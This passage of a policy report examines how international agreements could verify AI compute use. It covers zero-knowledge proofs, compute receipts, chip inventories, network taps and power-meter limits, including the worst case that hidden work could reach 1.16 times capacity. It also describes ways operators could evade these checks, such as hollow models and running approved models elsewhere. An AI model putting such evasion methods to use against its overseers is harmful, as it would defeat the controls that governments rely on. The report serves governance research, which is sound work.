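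The 90% may be inflated. A proof shows that a calculation is correct, but not where or when it was run, so an operator could run the approved model somewhere else and present the proofs as this data centre's work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) also cites research on "hollow" models, which can pass zero-knowledge proofs with little computation. For example, a model with zeros in half of its layers would get the operator credit for twice the work its chips had done.

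### Accounting for every chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, a way to check that an operator has not hidden any workloads. The operator produces a receipt for every workload, and the receipts have to add up to the data centre's total capacity. If they do, and none of them is for a forbidden training run, the data centre had no capacity left for one. An operator that runs only scientific simulations could combine a month of receipts into a single statement that its chips did no AI work. But each receipt has to be tied to a particular chip and time. A zero-knowledge proof cannot do that by itself, so the hardware would have to sign the receipts, and the verifier would still have to trust the chip.

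The total is also hard to determine, because chips rarely reach their advertised speed. When Kimpson and colleagues ran plain matrix multiplications on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, it did 247 trillion operations per second, compared with a published peak of 312 trillion. An honest operator that ran only these multiplications all month would therefore seem to have a fifth of its capacity left over, twice the gap in the example. The verifier could count busy hours instead of operations, but would then need to know that the chip did no other work in those hours.

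Receipts cover only the chips the verifier knows about, so someone has to keep an inventory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that companies document every transfer of chips and components, and that inspectors monitor the factories with cameras, stock checks and interviews with employees. To find chips already in use, it proposes combining supply-chain records, intelligence work, data on power consumption, inspections of suspicious sites and tips from whistleblowers.

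Records of network traffic inside the data centre can expose unreported work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes devices, vetted by both sides, that log a random sample of the data passing between servers or racks. Chips that train a large model together normally exchange data constantly, which would be hard to hide. A similar device on the building's outside connection could reveal answers that match no receipt. A program that fits on one server and stores its results there would be much harder to notice.

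For that case, the verifier could test the chips' memory. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, mentions such a proposal by Mauricio Baker of the think tank RAND. In a typical test, the verifier fills the unused memory with random data and later demands pieces of it at short notice. If the operator can return them all in time, that memory had no room for a hidden model.

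### How much work a power meter can miss

Every operation takes energy, and the operator cannot easily fake the reading of a meter on the power cable. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss, even if it were perfectly accurate and the verifier knew which number format the declared work used. In the worst case, the hidden work could reach 1.16 times what the machine could do in that format running at full speed the whole time.

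The figure is so high because the energy per operation varies. On the A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers involved. A cheating operator can do its declared work with numbers that take little energy, while the verifier has to allow for numbers that take a lot. This leaves up to 1.09 picojoules per declared operation for hidden work, enough for about two 8-bit operations, which can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each. The hidden work also needs time on the chip. In the worst case, declared work fills 42% of the time, and the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast in the other 58%, which gives 2 × 0.58 = 1.16.

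This is an upper limit because it assumes the operator gets every advantage at once. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity without raising energy use above what honest work alone could have used.

The limit falls to 0.059 if the verifier can re-run the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed. This figure also assumes that the chip was already warm and that the hidden work resembles one of two language-model workloads the researchers measured. But no verifier can yet observe the clock speed reliably, and without it the limit stays at about 1 even if the verifier re-runs the work. All these figures are for single A100s. If 0.059 held for each of the 10,000 chips in the example, the hidden work could still equal that of almost 600 chips.

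### How ready the methods are

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty methods for governing AI models in use by how soon a regulator could demand them. Its ratings for cryptography and attestation are less favourable than most of the others.

| Method | Rating | What companies offered |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that a model ran in a TEE | Near-term, 2 to 3 years | Google and Amazon rent out protected machines but do not offer this for answers from their AI services |
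| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Requires research, 5 to 10 years | Nothing |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Requires research, 5 to 10 years | Nothing |
| Signed reasoning and tool calls | Currently deployable | Anthropic and Google sign them, mainly so that their own systems can detect changes |
| Reports of test results | Currently deployable, but cryptographic proof of the results requires research | Unsigned reports |

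The evidence consists of academic papers and product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, saved in May 2026. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed with five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty methods inadequate against a state that runs its own AI service, and none adequate. Most depend on a commercial platform to report honestly, and a state can run its models on other machines, which is the completeness gap again. Zero-knowledge proofs are among the seventeen because no company sells them, so their rating is not evidence that a state could forge one.

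In September, Ansari described the overhead of proofs for leading models as "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability", citing demonstrations on small models. Two months later, Pogorelec and Solberg reported overhead factors below 100 for FlashProve and Sable, on models far larger than those in the demonstrations Ansari cited. Xia and colleagues found that published systems now take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. An estimate of five to ten more years of research therefore looks too pessimistic.

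Ansari is still right about how much computing it would take to prove every answer. At an overhead of 50, a company would need 50 GPUs making proofs for each GPU that serves customers. If it proved one random answer in 100, the proofs would add 50% to its computing, and one in 1,000 would add 5%. Either rate would be enough to catch an operator that regularly uses the wrong model, though not one that does so once.

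Sampling does not avoid the integer model's slowdown, because the regulator could pick any answer, so every answer has to come from that model. In Solberg's test with 32 long prompts at once, the integer model produced 42% less text per second than the same model in standard 8-bit software. Better software could probably narrow that gap. FlashProve is also a prototype, not a service that a regulator could require companies to buy. Anthropic itself says only that such proofs could be part of a toolkit for checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

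### What proposed agreements leave to inspectors

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose relies mainly on finding and monitoring chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition that locates existing chips, tracks new ones and monitors how their owners use them. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access. The coalition would also develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to detect whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one. Better mechanisms would mean fewer inspections and more freedom to use chips for permitted work.

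If the technology cannot give the treaty's verification body sufficient assurance about what some chips are doing, the draft by Scher and colleagues would require the owner to switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods would confirm that they stay off. Cryptography would be most useful at sensitive sites, which could have more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access.

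The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. At the training speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take five years to reach the banned 10^24 operations, but they would pass 10^22 in 18 days. The limit would therefore help enforce the ban much more than the rule that smaller runs need approval. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, and no proof about a computation can show what researchers are working on.

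*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also relies on devices outside the chips. Network taps and physical sensors would form two separate layers of checks, so one could still work if the other failed. Compute accounting is a harder task for cryptography, because the receipts have to convince a rival state without revealing the workloads. Even with perfect receipts, inspectors would have to look for undeclared chips and check that nobody had tampered with the declared ones.

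### Protecting secrets or counting chips

The best reason to use cryptography in an agreement is that rivals will not show each other their models. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their plan. With zero-knowledge proofs, Chinese officials could check answers from an American data centre on their own computers, without seeing the weights or trusting American chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that developers have their own reasons to want such proofs, which could also reveal whether an insider had tampered with a model. This makes the technology more likely to exist before any treaty needs it.

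Cryptography could also protect users' privacy. Logging everything that enters and leaves a data centre means logging people's conversations. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. A proof that hides the prompt from the inspector would reduce this problem.

Inspection and chip counting directly address the computation that proofs miss, at lower cost. AI chips are easier to count because they are expensive and specialised, their supply chain is concentrated, and a leading model needs thousands of them. A chip that is switched off needs no proof. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear power as a precedent, where the US regulator stations two resident inspectors at each plant. A few inspectors per data centre would cost far less than 50 proving GPUs for every GPU in service.

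Evidence produced inside a data centre is also weakest when the adversary is a state. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, attestations from hardware in a building that a hostile state controls are probably not enough on their own, and measurements taken from outside are likely to be harder to manipulate in some ways. These measurements also protect secrets without cryptography, because they reveal little about the work being done.

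Inspectors and an inventory of chips would provide most of what is needed to enforce a ban on large training runs or an order to switch chips off. If a rule lets chips run only approved models, however, an inspector cannot tell by looking at a busy server which model it is running, so someone has to re-run a sample of its work or check a proof or an attestation. That evidence is worth collecting only if someone has also counted the chips, since otherwise the operator can use uncounted chips instead.

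### Legal status in late 2026

Ansari's review found no rule in force that requires a proof or attestation of which model gave an answer. It compares three sets of rules, all based on the amount of computation used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, which is in force, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order, now revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The UK's code of practice is still emerging and is not law. None of the three covers the use of a model after training, so none specifies whether a regulator should accept such a proof as evidence.

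The review does not cover every country, and a customer could still demand proofs in a private contract. No international agreement requires such proofs. Scher and colleagues have proposed a treaty, but they write that the political will for it does not yet exist.
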